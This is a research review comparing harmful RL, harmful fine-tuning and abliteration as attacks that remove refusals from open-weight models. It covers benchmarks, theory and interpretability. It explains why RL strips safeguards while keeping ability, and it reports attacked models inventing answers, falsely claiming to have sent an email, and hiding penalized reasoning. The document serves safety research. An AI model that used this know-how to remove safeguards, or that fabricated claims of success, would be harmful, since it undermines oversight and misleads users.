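| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after SFT (%) | Accuracy after RL (%) | Attack success, SFT (%) | Attack success, RL (%) |
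|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3 | 66.1 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 67.4 | 75.3 | 87.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 79.6 | 94.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 74.3 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 94.1 |

Harmful RL removed more refusals than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from every model, but it preserved clearly more accuracy in only two, both Llama models. In the other three, accuracy was almost the same after either attack. Harmful RL still lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy by nearly six points. On open-ended tasks such as writing and conversation, which a judge model scored out of 10, the five-model average was 7.66 before the attacks, 7.66 after SFT and 7.72 after RL.

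Kabir and Tiganj ran a wider range of tests on two models and included abliteration (direct editing of the parameters). All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B before | RL | Abliteration | SFT | Llama-3.1-8B before | RL | Abliteration | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 0.0 |
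| IFEval (following instructions) | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 45.5 | 47.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 | 51.8 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 32.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7 | 71.7 | 65.3 | 57.4 | 71.7 | 65.4 | 72.0 | 49.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 62.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 45.9 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.8 | 41.4 |

Harmful RL barely reduced Qwen's abilities. Llama's mathematics and programming were unaffected, but it lost three points on ARC-Challenge, six on HellaSwag, ten on TruthfulQA and 15 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Tests of mathematics and code alone would not have shown these losses. Abliteration did less damage to Llama than harmful RL did on the last three benchmarks in the table.

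The SFT results for Llama are so bad that they are weak evidence about supervised attacks in general. The model scored zero on HumanEval, which means it could no longer write a working program. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 64 harmful pairs, and its average accuracy afterwards was 67 percent, which would hardly be possible if its GSM8K score had collapsed in the same way.

Russinovich and colleagues did not test harmful SFT. They compared harmful RL with abliteration on fifteen models and six ability benchmarks, and concluded that harmful RL preserves more ability. The average depends heavily on the four Ministral models, for which they used abliterated versions published by other people. Some of those versions barely worked. The abliterated Ministral-14B-Instruct solved 1.7 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 84.8 percent for the original. Another abliterated version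 came from an older Ministral release than the model it was compared with. The table gives simple averages of the published scores, with the Ministral models listed separately.

| Models | Before (%) | RL, full prompt set (%) | RL, one prompt (%) | Abliteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Ministral models | 62.9 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 37.5 |
| Eleven other models | 70.3 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 68.7 |

On average across the eleven other models, harmful RL with the full prompt set preserved slightly more ability than abliteration, and the single-prompt version preserved slightly less, but some individual losses were large. Training on one prompt cut Qwen3-14B's GSM8K accuracy from 92.1 to 70.6 percent and the R1-distilled Llama-8B's instruction-following score from 58.6 to 25.0 percent. These losses occurred even though Russinovich and colleagues had tuned the training for each model family to avoid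 them.

### How good were the supervised attacks?

A model trained with SFT learns to copy the style and quality of its training answers as well as to comply with requests. Feng and colleagues took their answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset from 2023. If those answers were short, careless or written without any reasoning steps, some of the measured loss of ability would come from the dataset and would shrink with a better one.

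Results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that the quality of the answers matters a great deal. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, SFT at the middle learning rate lowered the model's GSM8K score by 56 points. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate on the same model, with 64 answers from a much larger model, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. GSM8K was one of the three tests in that average, so a 56-point loss on it would have lowered the average by about 19 points. Their attack also succeeded on 80 percent of harmful prompts. The two experiments also differed in the number of answers and other details, so the quality of the answers may not be the whole explanation. Still, Liu and colleagues' result shows that harmful SFT can remove most of this model's refusals without a large loss in accuracy.

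SFT also reduced accuracy more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is odd if it simply damages reasoning, since damaged reasoning should affect hard problems at least as much. In the same run by Feng and colleagues, the model lost 56 points on grade-school problems but only nine on the harder MATH problems. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, SFT cut Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 81.3 to 51.6 percent, but its accuracy on MATH only from 29.4 to 28.4 percent.

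This may be because SFT taught the models to answer simple-looking questions immediately instead of working through them, but neither group tested this. It also would not explain why Kabir and Tiganj's Qwen model lost slightly more on a set of hard mathematics problems (12 points) than on GSM8K (nine points).

The amount of supervised data in Feng and colleagues' experiment is also unclear. Their main text describes the same dataset for both attacks, which would mean 4,000 harmful prompts with answers added for SFT, but an appendix gives 15,000 supervised pairs. The 500 training steps in their list of costs fit the smaller number, since 15,000 pairs would have taken nearly 1,900 steps. If the larger number is correct, SFT used almost four times as much data, which could have moved the model further from its original behavior.

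The learning rate also affects how much ability a model keeps after harmful RL. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3 with harmful RL at three learning rates. Average accuracy at the end of training was 80.9 percent at the lowest rate and 54.9 percent at the middle rate, with almost the same attack success. At the highest rate, the model collapsed and scored zero on both accuracy and attack success. The advantage of harmful RL in these experiments is that small updates were enough to remove the refusals, whereas SFT on the two Qwen models in Feng and colleagues' study needed larger ones.

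Feng and colleagues' RL runs also included a small KL penalty, which the standard SFT objective lacks. The penalty probably did not decide the outcome, because when Liu and colleagues left it out, Llama-3 ended with slightly higher accuracy than with it (80.9 compared with 80.1 percent).

The choice of when to stop training could matter more. Liu and colleagues report each model at its most harmful point, which treats both attacks alike, but an attacker who also cared about ability might stop SFT earlier. In a preliminary search on Llama-3, SFT reached an attack success rate of 81 percent after about a third of the training used in the final comparison, and the rest added only about three points. Kabir and Tiganj found a sharper tradeoff between compliance and ability. When they stopped SFT early, the model complied noticeably less than after harmful RL, but its abilities deteriorated when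 they continued. They acknowledge that part of the difference may come from not matching the learning rate or the number of updates between the two methods.

Some supervised attacks also appear to have done little obvious damage to the models' abilities. For *Illusory Safety* (2025), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, along with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None of the four had a harmfulness score above 6 percent on StrongREJECT before the attack, and all four scored above 80 percent afterwards. For the R1-based model, half of the training examples were ordinary requests that the model itself had answered, which may have helped it keep its usual way of responding.

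Murphy and colleagues read the responses to judge their quality and found that the R1-based model typically gave detailed answers, some with reasoning. They did not report mathematics or knowledge benchmarks, so a moderate loss of ability could have gone unnoticed. Another version of their attack had an even higher harmfulness score, over 93 percent, but its outputs contained no reasoning and were much worse. The two supervised attacks on the same model therefore had similar harmfulness scores but very different effects on its ability.

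### Reward hacking

Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning is vulnerable to reward hacking. In harmful RL, the model can learn to give vague, false or unusable answers that the judge scores as compliant. Feng and colleagues point out that solving this problem would let researchers measure harmfulness more accurately and would also make attacks fail less often. Russinovich and colleagues had already adjusted their judge to resist common forms of reward hacking.

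Kabir and Tiganj found that after harmful RL, their models complied even with requests they couldn't fulfill, claiming to have carried out actions for which they had no tools. The models also accepted almost any false premise. On a test with questions about things that don't exist, the rate of made-up answers rose from 16 to 97 percent for Llama and from 61 to 99 percent for Qwen. Harmful SFT produced almost the same rates, so harmful RL had no advantage over it on this test. After abliteration, the rates were 13 percent for Llama and 76 percent for Qwen.

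This flaw offers little lasting protection. Kabir and Tiganj trained the RL-trained models for 50 more steps, rewarding them for admitting when they could not do something. Llama's rate of invented answers fell to 2 percent and Qwen's to 79 percent, but both models still complied with most harmful requests.

Reward hacking also complicates the comparison with SFT, because harmful RL trains a model to satisfy one judge and the evaluation then uses another. Most of these studies use a different model for the evaluation, but this helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. Both might favor long, confident answers, for example. Liu and colleagues report that models often kept disclaimers after harmful SFT but answered directly after RL. A judge may score an answer with a disclaimer lower even when the rest of it is equally useful to an attacker.

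Automatic judges can also classify nonsense as harmful. Russinovich and colleagues found that the abliterated version of Ministral-14B-Reasoning solved fewer than 1 percent of GSM8K problems, yet the classifier LlamaGuard-3-8B counted 98 percent of its AdvBench responses as harmful. StrongREJECT's own evaluator gave the same model a score of 0.6 percent. Feng and colleagues compared automatic judges with human ratings of 480 responses and found that LlamaGuard-3 wrongly classified many safe responses as harmful.

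Kabir and Tiganj compared the methods more directly by counting responses that were both compliant and valid. On Llama, 66 percent of prompts produced such a response after harmful RL, 60 percent after abliteration and 31 percent after SFT, although their SFT model was badly damaged. On Qwen, harmful RL had almost no advantage in producing usable harmful answers, with 56 percent against 54 percent for each of the other two methods, whereas it led by 13 points on WMDP-evil in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

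### What a fair comparison would need

A fairer test would train the SFT model on answers sampled from a model that harmful RL had already altered. Both models would then learn from similar content, so any remaining difference in ability would be more likely to come from the training method than from badly written answers in the supervised data.

Researchers would also need to tune both attacks with equal care and compare them at the same level of harmfulness. They would measure harmfulness and ability at several learning rates and stopping points for each method, then check whether harmful RL still preserves more ability when the two models comply equally often. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show which of the smaller gaps are due to chance.

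The tests need to separate ability from willingness and style. When a model fails mathematics problems, researchers could check whether it has lost the ability to solve them or has only stopped writing out its working. On WMDP-evil, they could ask each question in both its neutral and its malicious wording. For open-ended harmful requests, specialists would have to check at least a sample of the answers for accuracy, since a judge model may not be able to distinguish correct answers from convincing but wrong ones.

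The three studies that compared harmful RL directly with harmful SFT also used only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Murphy and colleagues ran a supervised attack on a 70-billion-parameter model, but they did not run harmful RL on it.

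## Why would reinforcement learning leave a model's ability intact?

The usual explanation is that harmful RL trains a model on its own responses, making some more common and others rarer, so the model ends up writing things it could already write. Harmful SFT instead trains it on text that a person or another model wrote. Every unfamiliar word choice in that text requires some change to the model, even if the choice has nothing to do with refusing. Liu and colleagues explain their results in roughly this way.

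For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the argument can be worked out exactly.

### Reweighting existing responses

Let π₀ be the safety-aligned model and π the model in training. Suppose that for each prompt x, training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a response sampled from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximizes this expression is

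π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, use this standard result to compare RL with SFT. To check it, solve the formula for π₀ and substitute that into the first expression, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

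The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Suppose a model complies with some request 10 percent of the time, the judge gives compliance a reward of 1 and refusal 0, and β is 0.2. Then exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so compliant responses get a total weight of 0.1 × 148 = 14.8. Refusals keep their weight of 0.9, so compliance rises to 14.8 / 15.7, or 94 percent.

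Training multiplies the probability of every compliant response by the same factor, so the odds among them stay the same. If the original model gave a correct answer 6 percent of the time and a wrong one 4 percent, the trained model gives them about 57 and 38 percent of the time, still a ratio of three to two. It produces far more correct answers without having learned anything about the subject.

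The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is

0.94 log(0.94 / 0.10) + 0.06 log(0.06 / 0.90) ≈ 2 nats

(A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.) This divergence is the total for the whole response, however long it is, because only how often the model complies has changed. If the first few words determine whether a response complies, the whole change is in those words, and the model continues from them as it would have before.

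A weaker penalty increases compliance, but the divergence soon levels off.

| β | Compliance after training (%) | KL divergence (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9 | 2.30 |

The ceiling is log 10, or 2.30 nats, because the model initially complied one time in ten. For a model that complied one time in a thousand, the ceiling would be 6.9 nats, although training might then rarely sample a compliant response that it could reward.

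Now suppose SFT teaches the model to write 200-token answers in someone else's style, and each token of that text is on average one nat less likely (about 2.7 times less probable) under the original model than under a model that has mastered the style. Mastering the style then moves the model by 200 nats per response, about a hundred times as far as in the reweighting example. One nat per token is only an illustration. The distance would be smaller for answers from a closely related model, and a short or gentle round of SFT would stop well before the model had mastered the style.

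The reweighting argument also has limits. Real judges often grade on a scale, which changes the odds among compliant answers. With β at 0.2, the odds of an answer that scores 1.0 over one that scores 0.8 rise by a factor of 2.7. If the judge scores confident answers above correct ones, training will favor confidence at the expense of accuracy. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover mathematics problems that never appear in training, even though the same parameters produce those answers. Experiments are needed to show whether a small change on the training prompts means a small change elsewhere.

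### Attacks without a KL penalty

The penalty can't explain why models keep their ability in the harmful RL experiments, because most of these experiments used little or no penalty. Kabir and Tiganj turned it off, and Feng and colleagues kept it very weak. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of their attack on Llama-3, which averaged 78.3 percent accuracy before the attack.

| KL penalty | Attack success (%) | Accuracy (%) |
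|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 80.9 |
| In the training objective | 94.1 | 80.1 |
| Subtracted from the reward | 87.2 | 79.8 |

The penalty made the attack somewhat weaker and preserved no additional accuracy.

Harmful RL left the model close to the original. Liu and colleagues measured a divergence from the original of 0.03 on harmful prompts and 0.02 on ordinary prompts after harmful RL, compared with 0.18 and 0.13 after harmful SFT. These must be averages per token, although the paper doesn't say so, because a model that goes from complying with 2 percent of harmful prompts to complying with 97 percent has to diverge from the original by more than 3.5 nats per response.

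Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a reason why RL might stay close to the original model without a penalty. They prove that if you sample responses from a model and keep only those that earn a reward of 1, the kept responses follow the distribution closest in KL divergence to the original among all those that always earn the reward. In the example above, this is the policy that always complies, at 2.30 nats. They also prove that policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 ends at the closest policy that always earns the reward, among those the model can represent.

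The second proof assumes that if a model can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them, which isn't generally true of neural networks. Real training also uses a handful of samples per prompt, so it reinforces whichever compliant answers come up. The proofs describe a tendency of on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just sampled, but they don't guarantee the outcome of a particular attack.

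### Forgetting after ordinary training

The main tests of this idea come from research on catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. None of these studies trained models to comply with harmful requests.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and compared it with SFT over dozens of runs with different settings. As the new skill improved, RL barely changed scores on benchmarks of the models' earlier abilities, while SFT lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

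They then looked for a measure that would predict how much ability a model loses. They used a small network that labels pictures of digits and clothing, because large models are expensive to train repeatedly. They retrained it only on the digits, and counted any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. Many different labelings were therefore equally good, just as many wordings of an answer can be. The KL divergence between the original and retrained networks on the digits accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In the language models, the figure was 71 percent. Measures of how far the small network's parameters or activations had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 percent.

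In the small network, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels that required the least KL divergence. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. In these tests, the training answers mattered more than the algorithm. The published comparisons of harmful RL and harmful SFT do not control for those answers.

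Unlike SFT, GRPO also pushes the model away from bad responses. To test whether this or sampling from the current model reduces forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. Two methods sampled from the current model and two used fixed data. In each pair, one method also learned from bad responses. Both methods that sampled from the current model caused little forgetting, while both that used fixed data caused more.

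Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In their experiments, SFT and GRPO differed most when used to train Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. SFT raised the model's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

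Two of the other tasks measured safety, and a model did well on them by continuing to refuse. Ordinary RL thus tends to preserve refusals along with everything else, while harmful RL removes them because its reward penalizes them.

One of Chen and colleagues' results doesn't fit the explanation that SFT causes forgetting because it trains a model on text the model didn't write. They ran SFT on correct answers that the original model had written itself. By Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, those answers follow the successful distribution closest to the original model's, so the model should have forgotten little. But Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after SFT on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 points after SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers and 0.3 points after GRPO.

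Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused little or no forgetting when two Qwen models were trained on their own answers, collected again at the start of each pass through the data. They conclude that the samples must be updated as the model changes. Another possibility is that repeated large updates on a fixed set of answers push a model far from the distribution that produced those answers and toward memorizing them.

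### The learning rate as a rival explanation

If large updates are the problem, smaller ones should help SFT too. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested this in several of the same settings. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU, using a lower learning rate and fewer examples per update. SFT then matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no loss on the others. For Qwen2.5-7B learning to use tools, gentler training lowered the score on the new task by one point but kept the score on the old ones nine points higher.

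They argue that earlier studies chose the SFT settings that did best on the new task and ignored how much those settings harmed performance on other tasks. But in their own results, on-policy training still has some advantage. On questions from the American bar exam, the best SFT run gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other tasks, while an on-policy method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. This method uses no reward and trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. It also tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT.

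*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of training one model to imitate another, also found that the learning rate affected forgetting more than the source of the training text did. At equal learning rates, training a model on its own samples usually caused slightly more forgetting.

This objection applies directly to the harmful experiments. Kabir and Tiganj used a learning rate a hundred times higher for SFT than for RL. But in Feng and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, SFT at a low rate left most refusals in place, so lowering the rate alone didn't make it as effective an attack as RL. None of the three studies that compared the attacks chose its SFT settings by weighing compliance against retained ability, as Joshi and colleagues recommend. If someone did, the advantage of harmful RL could shrink considerably.

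The source of the training text still matters, though. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares SFT data with text that models generate themselves. The SFT data contained many tokens to which the model gave very low probability while strongly predicting a different one, and the model's own text contained few. Leaving those tokens out of training nearly eliminated the forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B damaged a Gemma model's other abilities much more broadly than those of a smaller Qwen3 model. The paper attributes this to the better match between the two Qwen models.

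A model can also lose abilities because its training data has no examples of them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with one old behavior and one new one. SFT on examples of only the new behavior eventually drives the old one's share to zero, and mixing in old examples prevents this. This may help explain why the supervised attack by Murphy and colleagues, in which half the examples were ordinary requests, did little obvious damage.

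### Is KL divergence the right measure?

Later studies found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. Across Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was 0.52. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but among the SFT runs, those with larger divergence did not reliably forget more.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a different measure of how far a model's responses have moved. Two of its training runs moved the responses almost exactly the same distance, but the model trained with SFT kept 83 percent of its earlier performance and the one trained on its own samples kept 95 percent.

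In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B kept more of its other abilities after RL than after SFT, even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that the model used to answer chemistry questions. After SFT, the model still used 52 percent of those heads, compared with 68 percent after RL. The result comes from only one small model, and the RL training started from the SFT model, so it compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

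In many experiments, models whose outputs diverge little from the original model's also keep their abilities, but low divergence doesn't fully explain why. A model's outputs can change a good deal while most of its internal workings stay the same, or change little while its internal workings change a lot.

### Activations after an attack

Kabir and Tiganj looked inside models that had actually undergone harmful training. They compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B after harmful RL, harmful SFT and abliteration.

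The researchers first recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then used two standard measures, centered kernel alignment and representational similarity analysis, to compare which prompts each attacked model and its original treated as alike or different. By both measures, the models trained with harmful RL stayed closest to the originals and diverged mainly in the later layers. The SFT models diverged most, and did so across all layers. Abliteration had an effect similar to RL's in Qwen, but in Llama the differences began in much earlier layers.

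This pattern fits a model that processes requests much as before but responds to them differently. It would also appear if RL had simply made smaller updates than SFT, which is likely given the difference in learning rates. In the digit experiment, changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly. Kabir and Tiganj say the measures are descriptive and don't prove that a model's representations of safety have survived.

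### Recognizing harm and complying anyway

Kabir and Tiganj tested more directly whether models still recognize harm, by asking them. For each harmful request, the models rated how clearly it violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. Kabir and Tiganj read the ratings from the probabilities each model assigned to a set of answer letters, so it didn't have to write a well-formed reply.

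After harmful RL, both models gave ratings close to the original models' ratings on all three questions. After SFT, the ratings fell sharply. Abliteration lowered them somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

The collapse after SFT may not be specific to safety. The Llama SFT model did little better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so its ratings of harm may also be meaningless.

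Harmful RL also weakened Llama's moral judgment. On ETHICS, a set of tests about right and wrong, its scores fell from 70.8 to 62.1 percent on everyday moral judgments and from 87.0 to 70.2 percent on questions about virtues and vices. Qwen's scores hardly changed.

A model's ability to recognize harmful requests is also different from its ability to predict how it would respond to them. In Kabir and Tiganj's printed examples, the RL-trained Qwen model described itself as no more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests. The RL-trained Llama model described itself as more likely to comply, but so did the original Llama.

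Kabir and Tiganj then tested whether the retained judgments could still affect behavior. They added an instruction for the model to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse, and whether an answer would enable harm. The table shows the average harmfulness of responses to AdvBench prompts, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Attack | Direct request | With safety reflection |
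|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful RL | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful SFT | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful RL | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful SFT | 4.9 | 2.5 |

In the Qwen results, one added instruction brought the RL-trained model down to the lowest possible score but barely affected the SFT model. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that RL-trained models keep an awareness of harm that reflection can draw on, and that SFT models have lost it and don't respond.

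The Llama results don't support this. The SFT model's score fell by 2.4 points and the RL-trained model's by 2.3, and the SFT model ended up slightly less harmful. Perhaps the damaged SFT model became incoherent when given a longer instruction, and the judge gave incoherent answers a low score. It may also have remained better able to recognize harm than its ratings suggested. Kabir and Tiganj do not report a test that would distinguish these possibilities, so the evidence for the contrast comes from one model.

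The reflection prompt is more useful as a probe than as protection for an open-weight model, because an attacker who runs the model can leave it out.

### Restoring the refusal direction

Earlier work found that refusal depends heavily on one or a few directions in a model's activations. Kabir and Tiganj measured how much of the original refusal direction each attacked model still used to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Harmful RL preserved much more of it than SFT did, and abliteration removed nearly all of it, as designed.

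They then tried to repair the models. If v is the refusal direction, a model's activation h on some prompt can be split into a part along v, of size a, and a remainder. The repair leaves the remainder alone and moves a toward the value a₀ that the original model has on the same prompt:

h_repaired = h + λ(a₀ − a)v

When λ is 1, the component along v returns exactly to its original size, and larger values overshoot it. Kabir and Tiganj tried several strengths and layers and reported the best result for each model. They also tried random directions to check that any improvement was specific to v.

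The repair restored many refusals after abliteration, some after harmful RL and almost none after SFT. The partial result for RL makes sense if the refusal direction is still largely intact but later parts of the model no longer respond to it by refusing, since restoring the direction would then change little. SFT seems to have changed too much else in the model for restoring one direction to help.

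The procedure needs the original model's activations for every prompt, so it is a diagnostic tool and not a practical way to fix a model. It also tests only one of the directions that refusal may depend on.

### Claiming to do the impossible

Harmful RL impaired the models' ability to recognize their own limits. Kabir and Tiganj asked Qwen to send an email, which it had no means of doing. The original model replied that it couldn't. The abliterated and SFT models replied that they had sent the message, and the RL-trained model wrote a finished email without mentioning that it couldn't send it.

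The same tendency lies behind the invented facts described earlier, and reweighting may explain it. A reward for compliance makes the model less likely to decline, and saying "I can't do that" is declining, whether a rule forbids the task or the model lacks a tool for it. Training on harmful requests could therefore suppress the model's honest admissions that it can't do something, along with its refusals.

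The loss of refusals can't fully explain the invention, because abliteration removed Llama's refusals without making it invent more. Harmful SFT led to as much invention as harmful RL did, so the cause may be training a model only on examples of compliance, with either method.

Teaching the RL-trained models to admit their limitations also did little to make them refuse harmful requests. This additional training used only 16 prompts, about missing tools, impossible actions, false premises and questions that left out necessary details. Llama almost stopped inventing answers, but its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81 to 76 percent. Qwen improved less, and its compliance hardly changed. Llama also lost some ability. Its score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, had dropped from 73.9 to 69.7 percent after harmful RL, and it dropped again to 65.6 percent after the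 additional training.

The Llama result shows how easily an attacker could stop a model from falsely claiming success. Someone checking an unfamiliar model might otherwise take those claims as a sign of harmful training.

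## What is different about reasoning models?

A reasoning model can identify a request as harmful in its chain of thought before it answers, which gives it an extra chance to refuse. In the published experiments, harmful RL still removed refusals from reasoning models about as thoroughly as from other models. Where researchers examined the reasoning, it had changed along with the answers.

There is less evidence about reasoning models. Most experiments used ordinary instruction-tuned models, which answer directly. All the models attacked by Cao and by Kabir and Tiganj were of this kind, as were all three in the main comparison by Feng and colleagues. All measurements of activations after an attack also come from ordinary instruction-tuned models.

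Russinovich and colleagues attacked the largest set of reasoning models, eight in total. Three are R1-distilled models, which imitate R1's reasoning. These three started with weak safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how a carefully aligned reasoning model would respond.

### How a reward for the answer changes the reasoning

An outcome reward scores only a reasoning model's final answer, while a process reward also scores its chain of thought. Developers often use outcome rewards to train reasoning models. Harmful RL can use them too, with a judge that reads only the answer.

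The reasoning still changes, because the model's probability of producing reasoning z and then answer a is

π(z, a | x) = π(z | x) π(a | x, z)

and GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the answer scores well, the update raises the probability of the reasoning that came before it as well as the probability of the answer.

Over many samples, reasoning gains or loses probability according to the answers it tends to produce. Suppose a model weighs a harmful request against its safety rules in 90 percent of its responses and simply plans an answer in the other 10 percent. It complies 2 percent of the time after weighing the rules and 90 percent of the time after planning an answer. With a reward of 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, the average reward is

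0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.108

Responses that plan an answer score 0.79 above this average, and those that weigh the rules score 0.09 below it. Training therefore makes planning more common, even though the judge never reads the planning.

The model could also learn to comply while writing that it ought to refuse. But in this example, five out of six compliant responses contain planning, so training mostly reinforces planning. An outcome reward changes a model's reasoning more when its answers follow that reasoning more closely.

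Long responses can weaken this effect. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a long response counts for less than a token in a short one. Liu and colleagues note that this favors refusals, which are usually short, and that long reasoning dilutes the reward in the same way. On Llama-3, which doesn't write a chain of thought, removing this length imbalance raised attack success by only one percentage point. They did not report the same comparison for a reasoning model.

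### What happens to the chain of thought

Huang and colleagues saw this change in GPT-OSS-20B. Their reward model scored the final answers without receiving the chain of thought. GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning showed an intention to refuse before training, but afterwards it showed an intention to comply and was mostly about how to answer. Their example request concerned a type of software attack absent from the training prompts, so the change had spread beyond the training material.

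This result is expected when training applies the same advantage to the reasoning and the answer, although Huang and colleagues call it surprising. It is also only an example, as they did not count how often the reasoning changed or how often the model still considered refusing but complied.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both gpt-oss models learned to refuse through deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before answering. The GPT-OSS-20B example suggests that harmful RL can undo this habit even when the reward doesn't score it.

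Liu and colleagues describe a similar reversal in the reasoning models they attacked. The models had used the chain of thought to consider ethical concerns, but after harmful RL they used it to work out an answer to the harmful request. After harmful SFT, the chain of thought was empty, probably because the supervised answers came from a model that didn't write out its reasoning. The SFT version of Qwen3-8B lost no accuracy on ordinary tests, so the loss of reasoning may have made little difference on those tests, or it may have affected only harmful requests.

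They also tested how much Qwen3-8B's chain of thought protected it. Users can turn this model's reasoning on or off, so the same model can be compared with and without it.

| Chain of thought | What the reward scored | Attack success (%) | Accuracy on ordinary tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Answer | 91.5 | 85.1 |
| On | Answer | 69.7 | 86.6 |
| On | Reasoning and answer | 84.0 | 85.7 |

With an outcome reward, the attack's success rate was about 22 percentage points lower when the model reasoned first. Also scoring the reasoning closed most of that gap, and sampling more responses to each prompt raised attack success to 94 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought keeps some defensive value. In this experiment, it mainly made the attack take more work. They did not report results for the larger number of samples with reasoning turned off, so it isn't clear whether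 reasoning still gave any protection with that many samples.

The R1-distilled Llama model, which had no dedicated safety training, showed no such resistance. An outcome reward was enough to make nearly all of its responses fully harmful. This suggests the protection depends on a model having learned to use its reasoning for safety.

A chain of thought that openly plans a harmful answer would be easy to spot, but only for someone who can read it, such as a company that hosts the model. OpenAI chose not to train the gpt-oss models' chains of thought directly, because its research had found that models penalized for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them while still misbehaving. Fine-tuning that rewards harmful compliance based only on the final answer doesn't penalize open planning either, so the model has no obvious reason to hide it.

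### How completely refusals disappear

Feng and colleagues tested one reasoning model, the R1-distilled Qwen-7B, using an outcome reward. The table compares it with two instruction-tuned models from the same study. The figures are percentages of responses BeaverDam-7B classified as unsafe.

| Model | HarmBench before | HarmBench after | StrongREJECT before | StrongREJECT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
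| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 24.75 | 46.00 | 37.38 | 69.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.75 | 45.00 | 5.75 | 78.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.50 | 45.50 | 0.96 | 78.91 |

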